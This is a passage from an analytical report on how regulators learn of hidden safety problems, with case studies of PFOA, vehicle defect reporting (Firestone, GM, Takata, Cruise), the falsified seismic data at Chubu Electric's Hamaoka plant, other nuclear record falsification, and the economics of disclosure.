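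Steenland and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health*, acknowledge that the C8 Science Panel had no comparison group exposed to as little PFOA as the general population. If PFOA had harmed even the least exposed residents, the panel's comparisons would have understated its effects. The panel also recognized that, because it studied many diseases, some would appear to be associated with PFOA by chance.

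None of this shows that EPA would have restricted PFOA in the 1980s if DuPont had reported the cord blood results. The agency began a priority review of the chemical 18 months after Bilott's letter, but by then it had other studies. It also rarely used its powers to restrict existing chemicals. By 1994 it had issued rules to control only five, and a court had overturned most of its asbestos ban. Early reporting would more likely have led to earlier research. The panel took six years to reach its conclusions, and it could have started long before 2005.

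If residents had known the water results sooner, they could have changed or filtered their water without waiting for a federal rule. The delay mattered because PFOA leaves the body slowly. EPA estimated that the amount in a person's blood halves about every 4.4 years. At that rate, someone with the local average of 83 ppb would take about 18 years to reach 5 ppb, even with no further exposure.

### How much else companies had not reported

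EPA had tried a partial amnesty ten years before Bilott's letter. In announcing its Compliance Audit Program, EPA (1991) explained that companies had told the agency they were reluctant to search their old files because the fines for what they might find were so high. The program offered fixed penalties, capped for each company, in return for a voluntary search. EPA later allowed extensions for companies with many records to review. Several companies eventually paid $1 million each, which suggests they had many overdue studies.

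The audit program ended in 1996 after covering only studies of harmful effects. EPA dropped a planned second phase on contamination, which might have brought in the Lubeck results. DuPont took part and settled its audit in October 1996, but kept the cord-blood result in its files. Such an audit relies on a company to reconsider its own decision to withhold a document.

A later case shows the extent of under-reporting more clearly. In May 2006, five months after the PFOA settlement, DuPont told EPA that it had failed to submit 176 toxicity studies on rats. EPA judged that 57 of them, about a third, had contained reportable information, according to the Center for Public Integrity. If DuPont had submitted all 176 when it got the results, EPA would also have had to read the 119 that contained no reportable information.

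### Confidential names and clearer thresholds

The public may learn little even from a report that reaches EPA. The agency can release health and safety information that a company has marked confidential, which it generally considers to include the chemical's name, but the law protects some details of manufacturing processes and mixtures. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, summarizes an older report in which companies claimed confidentiality in more than 25% of their substantial-risk notices, and in 80% of those they wanted to keep the chemical's identity secret. That is at least one notice in five, though EPA may not have accepted every claim. Workers cannot protect themselves from a chemical if the warning omits its name. DuPont claimed confidentiality for the chemical names in all three of its overdue 1997 rat studies.

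EPA's *Guidance Documents on Substantial Risk Notifications under TSCA* still referred companies to the 2003 policy in June 2026, so companies still decide for themselves whether a study meets the reporting threshold. Chemical companies have also complained about vague rules, and they asked for "bright lines" and a decision tree when EPA proposed new guidance on contamination in 1993. EPA could, for example, require a report whenever a company finds its chemical in umbilical cord blood, or in drinking water at levels above the company's own guideline. Either rule would have required DuPont to report, whatever it thought of the risk.

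A broader rule would require companies to report all their safety results on a schedule, as vehicle makers do with certain data on possible defects. At EPA's estimate of 27 hours per report, reporting DuPont's 176 studies would have taken about 4,750 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. A dated list of every study, with a line on each one's findings, would take much less time and let EPA request the studies it wanted. Incident reporting by AI developers involves the same choice between letting the company judge what to report and requiring a report whenever a fixed trigger is met.

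Requiring a company to report what it learns gives it a reason to learn less. DuPont would have had nothing to report in 1981 if it had never tested its workers' blood. EPA therefore needs to require tests as well as reports for chemicals that many people are exposed to.

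## Early-warning reports on vehicle defects

Companies that sell cars and tires in the United States have less discretion over what to report than DuPont, which decided for itself whether its findings on PFOA amounted to a substantial risk. Every three months they must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts of complaints, warranty claims and other possible signs of a defect, along with every claim that their product killed or injured someone. Congress required this in 2000, after tires that Firestone made for Ford came apart on the road.

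### What Firestone and Ford knew

The tread and outer steel belt peeled away from Firestone tires, often at high speed, and the driver lost control. Most of the crashes involved Ford Explorers. *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001) reports that Firestone sold about 47 million of the tires from 1991 to 1999, and that NHTSA recorded 46 reports of failures over the same period, or about one per million tires. When the agency opened an investigation in May 2000, it had 90 complaints, including reports of four deaths. Firestone already had 2,288 claims for property damage and 193 for injuries, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported.

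NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) describes how complaints of tread separation began to reach Ford from Saudi Arabia in July 1997, and later from Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela. Ford offered owners in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and South America free replacement tires, but did not tell NHTSA until the summer of 2000. American rules did not appear to require the company to report defects found in other countries.

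Ford and Firestone also examined tires from the southwestern United States, where the heat made failures more likely. They collected 243 tires from 63 vehicles, but Firestone cut open only seven and found internal separations in six. In April 2000 Firestone told Ford that the tires "revealed no deficiencies". Firestone needed to cut open more tires, including competitors', to find out whether the separations indicated a defect, because other makers' worn tires may crack too. When NHTSA later scanned Firestone's and competitors' tires, it found far more severe cracking in Firestone's.

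Ford's chief executive testified that the company did not know of a defect until it received Firestone's confidential claims data in July 2000. That is plausible for the American claims, because carmakers did not cover tires under their own warranties. Firestone said its usual measures of performance had shown no problem. Senator John McCain doubted both companies, citing a press account of a mid-1998 Firestone report that showed a sharp rise in claims.

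Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires in August 2000. By September 2001, complaints in NHTSA's database linked the recalled tires and similar ones to 192 deaths.

### What companies must now send

Congress responded in October 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA within five working days if they decide to recall a vehicle or part abroad that is substantially similar to one sold in the United States. It also raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million. Anyone who deliberately misleads NHTSA about a defect that has caused death or serious injury can go to prison for up to 15 years. The House Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000) includes a safe harbor from that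 criminal penalty for people who correct a false or missing report within a reasonable time.

The law also told NHTSA to write rules for early-warning reports, which it did in 2002. The quarterly reports contain both counts and documents:

| Information | What NHTSA receives | Whether NHTSA can trace it to one vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports of faults | The number in each category | Only by asking the company for more |
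| Reports of faults from people other than dealers, such as company employees | Copies | Yes |
| Claims and notices of death or injury | A record of each incident | Yes |

The company sorts most of this information under 24 codes, such as steering, seats and airbags. NHTSA's defects office runs four statistical tests on the figures and a text filter on the copied reports. If analysts see a possible trend, they refer it to screeners, who research it and may propose an investigation.

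The system has helped find defects. Tire makers began sending data in December 2003, and NHTSA's review of the data contributed to a recall of some Firestone Steeltex tires in 2004, according to the Department of Transportation.

### The switch that GM changed without changing its number

The ignition switch that General Motors (GM) used in the Chevrolet Cobalt, Saturn Ion and several other cars turned too easily. A bump in the road, or a knee against the key ring, could move it from "run" to "accessory". The engine then shut off, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

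After GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, its board hired a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team reviewed 41 million documents and conducted 350 interviews. He found that the engineer responsible for the switch, Ray DeGiorgio, had known it was below GM's specification when he approved it for production. GM staff knew by 2005 that the cars could stall, but a review that June concluded the problem was a limited concern.

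GM had a committee of engineers who worked on different systems of the car, so that someone would recognize when a fault in one system affected another, according to Valukas's (2014) *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*. But the engineers treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers and did not connect it to the airbags. GM's lawyers were seeing crashes and claims related to the ignition switch from early 2006, according to *ACC Docket*.

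In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new version of the switch that took more force to turn but kept the old part number, so anyone who relied on the parts records would have believed that cars with the old and new versions had the same switch. A GM investigator later noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 models and wondered whether the switch had changed. DeGiorgio denied it in 2009 and again under oath, and told Valukas that he did not remember approving the change. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that Valukas concluded the unchanged number kept GM's investigators from learning for years what had happened.

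GM commissioned the Valukas report, which critics thought too narrow. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* complains that it did not establish who chose the weaker switch in 2001, when a safer design was available. Valukas also set aside the 2,004 early-warning reports of deaths and injuries that GM had filed on the cars because, as he understood it, no one was accusing GM of failing to file them.

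At least 124 people died because of GM's defective ignition switch, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle federal criminal charges that included concealing the defect from NHTSA.

### Why NHTSA missed it

NHTSA nevertheless had plenty of evidence. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's watchdog, counted about 15,600 copied fault reports that GM had submitted on the recalled models since 2003. NHTSA had also received 9,266 complaints directly from consumers. Several of these documents described the defect precisely but appeared under unrelated codes:

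| Document | What it described | Code | Who chose the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaint, September 2003 | The driver's knee hit the keys and the engine shut off | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch | NHTSA's contractors |
| GM employee's report, March 2005 | The driver's knee hit the key holder and the car stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling | GM |
| GM repair bulletin, uploaded February 2007 | The key turned by accident and the car lost electrical systems | Steering | GM |
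| GM employee's report, May 2007 | The driver's knee hit the key ring and the ignition turned off | Electrical | GM |
| Death report on a Cobalt crash | The switch was in "accessory" and the airbags did not inflate, according to a state trooper | None of the listed systems | GM |

Some of this inconsistency was almost inevitable. A car can have more than 15,000 components, and NHTSA's analysts declined to advise companies on which of the 24 codes to use. An airbag part inside a seat could go under airbags, seats or electrical.

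Spreading reports of one defect across several codes can hide it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model normally generates 16 reports a quarter under each of four codes. If the reports arrive independently, each count will typically vary by about 4, the square root of 16. A defect that adds 12 reports to a single code raises it to 28, three standard deviations above normal, and an analyst would probably notice. If the company spreads the 12 reports evenly, each code rises only to 19, well within ordinary variation. Adding the four codes together does not solve the problem, because the total normally varies by about 8 and rises only from 64 to 76, or one and a half standard deviations. An analyst would do better to search the text of the reports for words such as "knee" and "key ring".

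Bad coding does not fully explain the failure, because NHTSA staff also read documents that named the cause. In 2007 two employees reviewed the file on the fatal Cobalt crash. It included the trooper's report, which attributed the airbags' failure to the switch, and data from the car showing the switch in "accessory". Neither employee connected the switch to the airbags' failure. The agency's own crash investigators had also suggested the link in a report that April, but the defects office told the auditors that it had not reviewed that report.

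That November a panel considered a proposal to investigate the airbags. The screener who wrote it had linked the problem to four deaths and 29 crashes. The panel declined, partly because its members thought the airbags had not inflated because the drivers were unbelted and the cars had left the road. One investigator had also found a complaint rate similar to that of comparable cars. The check was reasonable, but consumer complaints turned out to be a poor guide. In a 2011 comparison of 22 models with possible airbag problems, the Cobalt ranked only 15th in consumer complaints, but it ranked fourth in fatal incidents and second in injuries in the manufacturers' reports. These rankings may partly reflect how many Cobalts were on the road, but they were a good reason to look again.

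The screener assigned to monitor the problem at the panel's request left in 2008, and nobody took over. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's text filter could not read. Staff did not notice until after the recall. By then they had reviewed only one of 13 airbag reports that may have involved the switch.

The defects office was short of people and skills. In 2014 one employee initially screened about 330 consumer complaints a day and spent roughly half his time on other work, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. The staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no training in statistics and no baseline for what the results would look like without a defect. One test gave different results when they ran it again on the same data.

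NHTSA had enough evidence by 2007 to justify asking GM about the switch, although the important documents are easier to pick out after a recall than among thousands of others beforehand. NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. The audit did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have.

### Honda's missing claims and Takata's altered tests

NHTSA relied on what the head of its defects office called the "honor system". It had never used its power to inspect companies' records for compliance with the early-warning rules. Its requests for the documents behind companies' figures fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014 as its workload grew. Staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

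In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees called a carmaker about inconsistencies between its early-warning data and the deaths and injuries it had reported in an airbag recall. The company never fully explained the inconsistencies, and NHTSA did not press for an explanation. In October 2014, the company disclosed that it had omitted about 1,700 claims of death or injury. The DOT Inspector General's audit did not name the company, but the Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies it as Honda.

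Honda said it had failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims over 11 years, and blamed data-entry and programming errors as well as an overly narrow reading of the rules. In January 2015 NHTSA fined it $70 million, half for the missing claims (about $20,000 per claim) and half for missing warranty data. A large fine gives other companies a reason to check their own reports, though NHTSA imposed this one only after Honda had admitted the omissions.

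Takata supplied airbags to Honda and other carmakers, and some of its inflators could explode and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. Takata altered test data to hide the inflators' failures and sent the false reports to the carmakers. Early-warning reports would not have exposed this, because they cover complaints and incidents after a product is on the road. A carmaker could report all of those honestly while relying on a supplier's false tests.

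In November 2015 NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of up to $200 million on Takata, with $70 million payable in cash. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion, including $850 million for the carmakers and $125 million for people its airbags had injured. A carmaker or regulator can catch this kind of deception only by seeing the original measurements or repeating some of the tests.

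### Crash reports from automated cars

Since June 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes individually. Its order covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that controls both steering and speed, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The company does not have to decide whether the system was at fault.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's initial written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

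Cruise staff also met with regulators and tried to show them a video of the whole event. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that internet problems had interfered with some of these showings and that the staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The staff may have believed that the regulators had seen it in the video. That does not excuse leaving the dragging out of the written reports, because it was the clearest evidence that the car's software had made the injuries worse.

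California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and give the agency more information about its operations. That November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Losing the permits hurt the company far more than the fines did, because it could no longer run its driverless service in the state.

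An amendment to the federal order that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose worst consequence was a towed vehicle. More time may produce more accurate reports, but dropping the milder crashes makes it harder to see a pattern before someone gets hurt.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. According to the 2015 audit, a maker of recreational vehicles had failed to send early-warning data for more than ten years and partly blamed software. Such explanations may be true, but the regulator should check them against the company's logs, which would show when the company received the data on each crash.

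### Making use of the reports

Routine reporting has a clear advantage over asking companies to report only what they consider a substantial risk. GM's staff did not understand for years that the stalling and the airbag failures had the same cause, so a duty to report known dangers would have produced few reports. Routine reporting still required them to send NHTSA the trooper's report. NHTSA can also compare claims across companies, which no single carmaker can do.

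These benefits depend on someone at the agency reading the reports. A regulator that sets up a similar system should check that its software can open every file, and return any it can't open. It should search the text of the reports as well as count the codes. It should also assign each unresolved warning to a named person, with a review date, and reassign the warning when that person leaves.

The regulator also needs to know when reports are missing. It could sample deaths and injuries from lawsuits, insurers and news stories and check whether the company had reported each one. If a company had reported only 12 of 30 eligible cases, inspecting its records would be an obvious next step. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) urged NHTSA to collect information from a wider range of sources before the early-warning system began.

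Outsiders can do only part of this work for the agency. NHTSA treats the early-warning data on warranty claims, field reports and consumer complaints as confidential, partly to protect companies' commercial interests. An independent analyst cannot search the GM employees' reports for "knee" unless NHTSA or GM releases them. A regulator that keeps such data secret must either hire enough skilled staff to examine them or give outside researchers access under a confidentiality agreement.

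## Checking that the submitted records are true: nuclear cases

NHTSA might have found GM's faulty switch years earlier by reading its own files more carefully. Careful reading would have helped Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) much less, because Chubu Electric Power had given it a false account of how the company calculated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka nuclear plant. The NRA broadly accepted the result in September 2023, nine years after the first application.

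### How Chubu said it chose an earthquake

Hamaoka is on the coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, in the area where scientists expect a major earthquake along the Nankai Trough, an offshore plate boundary. Chubu shut the reactors down in 2011 at the government's request, after the Fukushima disaster, and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of them. It had to show that the two reactors could withstand the strongest shaking the site might experience (the design basis ground motion). A lower estimate of that shaking means less reinforcement and shorter construction.

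Chubu simulated future earthquakes using the stochastic Green's function method, which adds up many small simulated earthquakes along a fault to make a large one. Random numbers determine details such as where shaking starts in each patch of the fault, so two runs of the same earthquake produce different waves.

In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it dealt with this variation by generating 20 waves with different random numbers, averaging them, and taking the wave closest to the average as representative. It said it measured closeness across a range of vibration periods and in three directions. This rule leaves the company no choice of wave, provided it generates only one set of 20. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by a Japanese citizens' group critical of nuclear power, considers even the honest procedure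 too rough a test for a nuclear plant.

### What it did instead

Chubu Electric described two other methods in *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書*, the interim report it sent to the NRA and the industry ministry on March 31, 2026.

By 2012 at the latest, staff were regenerating sets until they had one they liked. They might combine ten starting values for one group of random numbers with ten for another, which gave 100 sets of 20 simulated waves, each with its own representative wave, and then pick one set. The waves were genuine and the arithmetic was right, but Chubu reported only the set it preferred and hid the other 99.

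In 2018 staff began choosing the wave first. That May, the NRA told Chubu to include an earthquake on a nearby fault called A-17 and to assume that earthquakes around the site could start closer to the surface, so Chubu moved the upper limit from a depth of 8 kilometers to 5. Under these assumptions, regenerating sets no longer produced a suitable wave. Staff therefore loaded all the waves into a spreadsheet (2,000 of them, if there were 100 sets), picked out those that stayed within a design limit the company had already drawn up, and selected one. Then they chose 19 other waves so that the selected one would be the closest of the 20 to their average.

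For earthquakes involving several faults at once, staff expected such strong shaking that they went straight to choosing the wave. They also checked the wave with the engineers responsible for the seismic design of the plant's equipment and buildings before adopting it. The plant's design therefore helped determine the design basis ground motion, which is supposed to set how strong the plant must be.

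Chubu had made 225 such selections. Chubu Electric's *報告の概要* (2026), a summary published with the report, divides them according to what the company could learn from its contractor's reports:

| How Chubu selected the wave | Direct selections | Selections that reused random numbers from a related case |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerated sets and picked one | 105 | 35 |
| Chose the wave first, then its companions | 3 | 2 |
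| Could not be determined | 77 | 3 |

Staff told the company's investigators that they had chosen the wave first in 80 cases, compared with three in the documents. Those three and the 77 undetermined cases also add up to 80, which suggests but does not prove that staff chose the wave first in most of the undetermined cases.

In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers found that at least 208 of the 225 selections involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Xinhuanet's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026) reports that the committee lacked the records to judge the other 17.

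It is not known how much Chubu understated the shaking. The company said in its March report that it had not yet established what the proper method would have produced, so the case does not show that the reactors would have failed in an earthquake. Kamisawa guesses that staff were trying not to go far above 1,200 gal, the horizontal limit already set for the two reactors (one gal is an acceleration of one centimeter per second squared). The highest horizontal figure Chubu submitted for the A-17 fault alone was 1,115 gal.

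### How far each method can shift the result

An invented example shows why choosing the wave first is much more powerful than regenerating sets. Suppose each wave has a single strength, and strengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation, s, of 100.

The average of 20 waves varies much less than a single wave does. Its standard deviation is s/√20, or about 0.22s. The lowest of 50 such averages lies, on average, 2.25 of these smaller standard deviations below the mean, which is

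2.25 × 0.22s ≈ 0.5s.

A company that generates 50 honest sets and submits the lowest will therefore get a strength of about 950. Generating 1,500 sets would lower it only to about 925.

Those 50 sets contain 1,000 waves. If the company ignores the sets and groups the 20 weakest waves together, their average will be about 2.4s below the mean, and at least one of them will probably be close to that average. The company can then submit that wave and truthfully say that it is the closest to the average of the 20.

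| Waves generated | Lowest of the honest sets | The 20 weakest waves as one set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 760 |
| 30,000 | 925 | 650 |

These totals are realistic. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chubu had a contractor select favorable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. But Chubu's staff were looking for waves that fit within a limit and did not necessarily choose the weakest. Real waves differ at many vibration periods and in three directions, so the wave closest to the average overall may still be unusually weak at a period that matters for a particular pump or pipe. Regenerating sets could therefore have shifted the real results by more than the example suggests.

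The one sign that a set is made up of the weakest waves is that their strengths are too similar. In the example, the standard deviation of the strengths is about 100 in an honest set, but about 33 for the 20 weakest of 1,000 waves. The company could hide this by adding a few stronger waves, but they would raise the average and undo some of the gain.

### The records that would have exposed it

A computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed, so anyone with the software, the inputs and the seeds can regenerate a wave exactly.

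At Hamaoka, each honest set of 20 came from one combination of starting values (seeds). If the NRA had rerun a set in which Chubu had picked one member first and the rest afterwards, it would have got a different 20. Rerunning would not have revealed that Chubu had generated several whole sets and chosen one, because the chosen set was genuine and would have come out the same. To detect that, the NRA needed a dated log of every run or proof that Chubu had fixed the seeds in advance. It could also have chosen the seeds itself after Chubu had handed over the software and inputs, leaving Chubu only one set to submit.

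The contractor's files were the best surviving evidence. They did not include results for the waves that Chubu rejected, but they contained enough detail about the process to show that Chubu had regenerated sets in 105 cases. One document also recorded that, for A-17 and another fault, waves had been swapped.

Chubu itself kept far fewer records. The company had no written plan for the work, gave the contractor detailed instructions in meetings and emails, and did not write down why it chose each wave. The NRA's inspectors found almost no records from when Chubu set the ground motion, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

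Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data. This criticism is fair, because asking for the records got results quickly once the NRA did it. On October 30, 2025, the NRA asked for the originals of the contractor's reports and of documents showing what Chubu had told the contractor to do. Less than four weeks later, the department responsible told Chubu's compliance office that it could not give the NRA a reasonable explanation.

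### Ignored warnings and an outside tip

In August 2018 someone in the department pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not explain how Chubu selected the representative waves. Others in the department later questioned the practice of choosing the wave first and said repeatedly that the documents should describe what the company actually did, but Chubu changed nothing. It had recently appointed experienced staff from outside the earthquake team to check the documents, but no rule required the person approving a document to make sure these reviewers' comments had been addressed.

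Senior managers also dismissed concerns whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu Electric had a strong financial reason to restart the reactors, because it expected to save about 260 billion yen a year in electricity purchases, as Kim reported in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*. The outside committee found that top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

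The NRA learned of the manipulation from an outside tip in February 2025 and contacted Chubu that May. After the first meeting, Chubu staff told the company's president that this was a technical matter they could explain. Chubu then retroactively collected and rewrote data affecting 69 of the 225 selections, Nuclear Engineering International reports. It did not admit the manipulation to the NRA until December 18, and the NRA began its formal inspection only on January 26, 2026, more than eight months after first contacting Chubu. A regulator that receives a credible tip about false records should secure copies of the files before questioning the company.

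On September 25, 2026, Chubu withdrew its applications. The NRA said this was the first time a company had withdrawn one because of misconduct, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. The president and chairman left at the end of the month. On November 6, the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations. On November 26, Chubu submitted its plan and announced penalties for 13 people, two of whom it asked to resign.

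Chubu Electric's plan includes stronger channels for internal whistleblowing, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. Those channels are a weak remedy by themselves, because staff had already reported the problem and their managers had ignored them. Reports have to go to someone who is not responsible for the restart schedule and has the power to act on them. The plan's promise of more outside monitoring is therefore more important. Chubu still intends to apply again.

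### How five other cases came to light

Nuclear companies in other countries have also submitted false records, and in most cases the regulator's routine document review missed them.

| Case | What was false | Who found out, and how |
|---|---|---|
| BNFL, Britain (1999) | Measurements of fuel pellets, copied from earlier batches | The company's quality-control staff noticed matching figures |
| Tokyo Electric, Japan (2002) | Inspection and repair records, with 29 suspected cases at 13 reactors | An engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the government |
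| Davis-Besse, United States (2002) | Statements about past inspections of the reactor's lid | Repair workers found a cavity in the lid |
| South Korea (2012–13) | 60 quality certificates covering 7,682 parts, and later the test results for safety cables | Informants tipped off the authorities |
| Creusot Forge, France (2016) | Irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files | The manufacturer found them in a review that followed the discovery of substandard steel |

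British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made fuel for a Japanese utility, Kansai Electric. A machine measured every pellet, and workers were supposed to measure 200 from each batch again by hand. Some copied in old figures instead. Copying is unusually easy to detect, because two real batches almost never produce the same readings in the same order. If each reading could take ten equally likely values, ten in a row would match by chance once in ten billion comparisons. British inspectors concluded that the fuel was still safe, since the automatic measurements were genuine. But BNFL had wrongly assured Kansai that the false data did not affect fuel already shipped to Japan, and the fuel eventually went back to Britain.

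The Tokyo Electric records concealed cracks and other damage, including in the steel shrouds around reactor cores. The engineer wrote to the Japanese government in 2000, but the public did not learn of the matter until August 2002. In the meantime, officials gave the company information that identified him, which could discourage other informants. By April 2003, all 17 of Tokyo Electric's reactors were shut down for inspections.

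That investigation also found that staff had pumped compressed air into the containment of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi during official leak tests in 1991 and 1992, so that it appeared to leak less than it did. The pressure readings were accurate, so an inspector who watched only the gauges would have had no reason for suspicion.

In South Korea, suppliers had forged certificates from the bodies that were supposed to have checked their parts. After a further tip in 2013, the regulator found that a testing company had falsified results for cables that carry control signals in an accident. It shut down two reactors and kept two others from operating until workers had replaced the cables. A buyer could have caught the forged certificates by asking the supposed issuer for its own copy, but this would not have worked for the cables, because the testing company itself had falsified the results.

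The first sign of problems at Creusot Forge came from physical tests, which found too much carbon in the steel of the vessel for a new reactor at Flamanville. The French regulator pressed the manufacturer, Areva, to examine the forge's past work. Areva found suspect files going back to 1965, about 50 of them for parts in French reactors then in use. Some were marked to distinguish them from ordinary files, so the forge had kept a record of irregularities that customers could not have discovered from the finished certificates alone.

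In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted plants like Davis-Besse to check the nozzles in their reactor lids for cracks. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to let it run the reactor until February 2002, partly by describing its earlier inspections as more thorough than they had been. In March workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking boric acid had eaten about six inches into the steel, leaving only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. In 2006 FirstEnergy accepted that employees had knowingly misled the agency and agreed to pay $28 million. The company had photographs from 2000 that showed rust-colored deposits on the lid, so looking at the original images would have been a better check than reading the company's letters.

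### Which checks find a false record

Comparing documents can catch careless falsification, but it was a weak way for Chubu to search for similar cases. By March 2026 its staff had compared about 44,000 pages of submissions for one reactor with the supporting evidence, and searched about 78,000 pages of that evidence for signs of improper instructions. They found nothing outside the earthquake calculations. The company acknowledged that this search could not detect misconduct that left no trace in the technical documents. Many of the checkers were also reviewing their own group's work.

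Raw records are harder to fake than summaries because the forger has to make many details agree. Run logs, instrument files and photographs can expose copied, swapped or missing results, especially if a contractor holds its own copy. They are less useful when the deception happened before the measurement, as in the Fukushima leak tests. A log can also omit calculations the company ran on another machine, so the reviewer should compare it with the contractor's invoices and computing records.

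Repeating the work is the most direct check. Simulations cost little to repeat, and a regulator could rerun a random sample of the 225 selections with its own seeds. Testing steel is more expensive and may destroy the part, but testing a few samples can show whether a supplier's certificates are reliable. A witnessed test is useful if the inspector chooses the sample and the time and inspects the equipment as well as the reading. If the company controls all of these, it may be able to fake the result while the inspector watches.

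Tips led to the discoveries at Hamaoka, at Tokyo Electric and in South Korea. The share of all falsification that tips expose is unknown, because nobody can count the cases that remain hidden. People who do the work know things that the file does not contain, and they can tell a regulator which file to ask for. A regulator can encourage them to come forward by keeping their names secret, accepting reports from contractors' employees as well as the company's own, and investigating quickly. Tips still need to be confirmed, since an informant can be mistaken or have a grudge. The NRA, for example, needed the contractor's reports to confirm what it had heard.

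These checks cannot reconstruct a choice that left no record. The committee could not judge 17 of Chubu's selections even with access to the company's staff and files. A regulator would be safer refusing any simulation submitted without its seeds and a complete run log, while the company can still produce them, than asking for them a decade later.

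## Disclosure to the regulator and disclosure to the public

Even a regulator that gets every log and report it asks for has to decide who else may see them. A developer's evidence can go to the regulator in confidence, to the public, or to both in different detail, as with the trial reports that Europe's drug regulator publishes. The cases so far differ in who had the evidence:

| Who knew | Case | What the others lacked |
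|---|---|---|
| Regulator but not public | Antidepressants | Doctors who read the journals did not see many of the failed trials in the FDA's files |
| Regulator but not public | GM ignition switch | Drivers could not read the fault reports that GM had sent to NHTSA |
| Company only | PFOA | EPA did not get DuPont's cord-blood result for nearly 20 years |
| Company only | Vioxx | The FDA did not get the intention-to-treat deaths for about two years |
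| Company only | Tamiflu | The European regulator had incomplete reports of most of the trials it was asked about |
| Regulator misinformed | Hamaoka | The NRA had a false account of how Chubu chose its earthquake waves |
| Regulator misinformed | Davis-Besse | The US nuclear regulator had an exaggerated account of past inspections |

Publishing the regulator's files would have helped most in the antidepressant and ignition switch cases. It would not have revealed the blood test, because EPA never received it. Publishing Chubu's documents would have given the public the same false account the regulator received, although outside seismologists might have asked for the calculations behind it.

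### Why silence should give bad news away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may disclose bad results even if no law requires it, because buyers will assume the worst of a company that stays silent.

Suppose five companies sell similar products with safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each company knows its own score and can publish it for free, but cannot lie about it. Buyers know the range of scores and pay more for a safer product. If nobody publishes, buyers can only assume that each product has the average score, 60, so the companies with 80 and 100 publish. The remaining three average 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the company with 40 publishes. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score anyway.

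This breaks down when buyers do not know whether a company ran the test. Suppose there are ten companies, two with each score, and only one of each pair has tested its product. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and buyers cannot tell them apart from a company that is hiding a result. The tested companies with 20 and 40 can now stay silent. The average score of the seven silent companies is

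(5 × 60 + 20 + 40)/7 ≈ 51.

The tested company whose product scored 60 still gains by publishing its result, but the one whose product scored 40 does not, and buyers overrate the product that scored 20 by 31 points. A public list of tests would prevent this, because buyers could see which companies had results they hadn't published.

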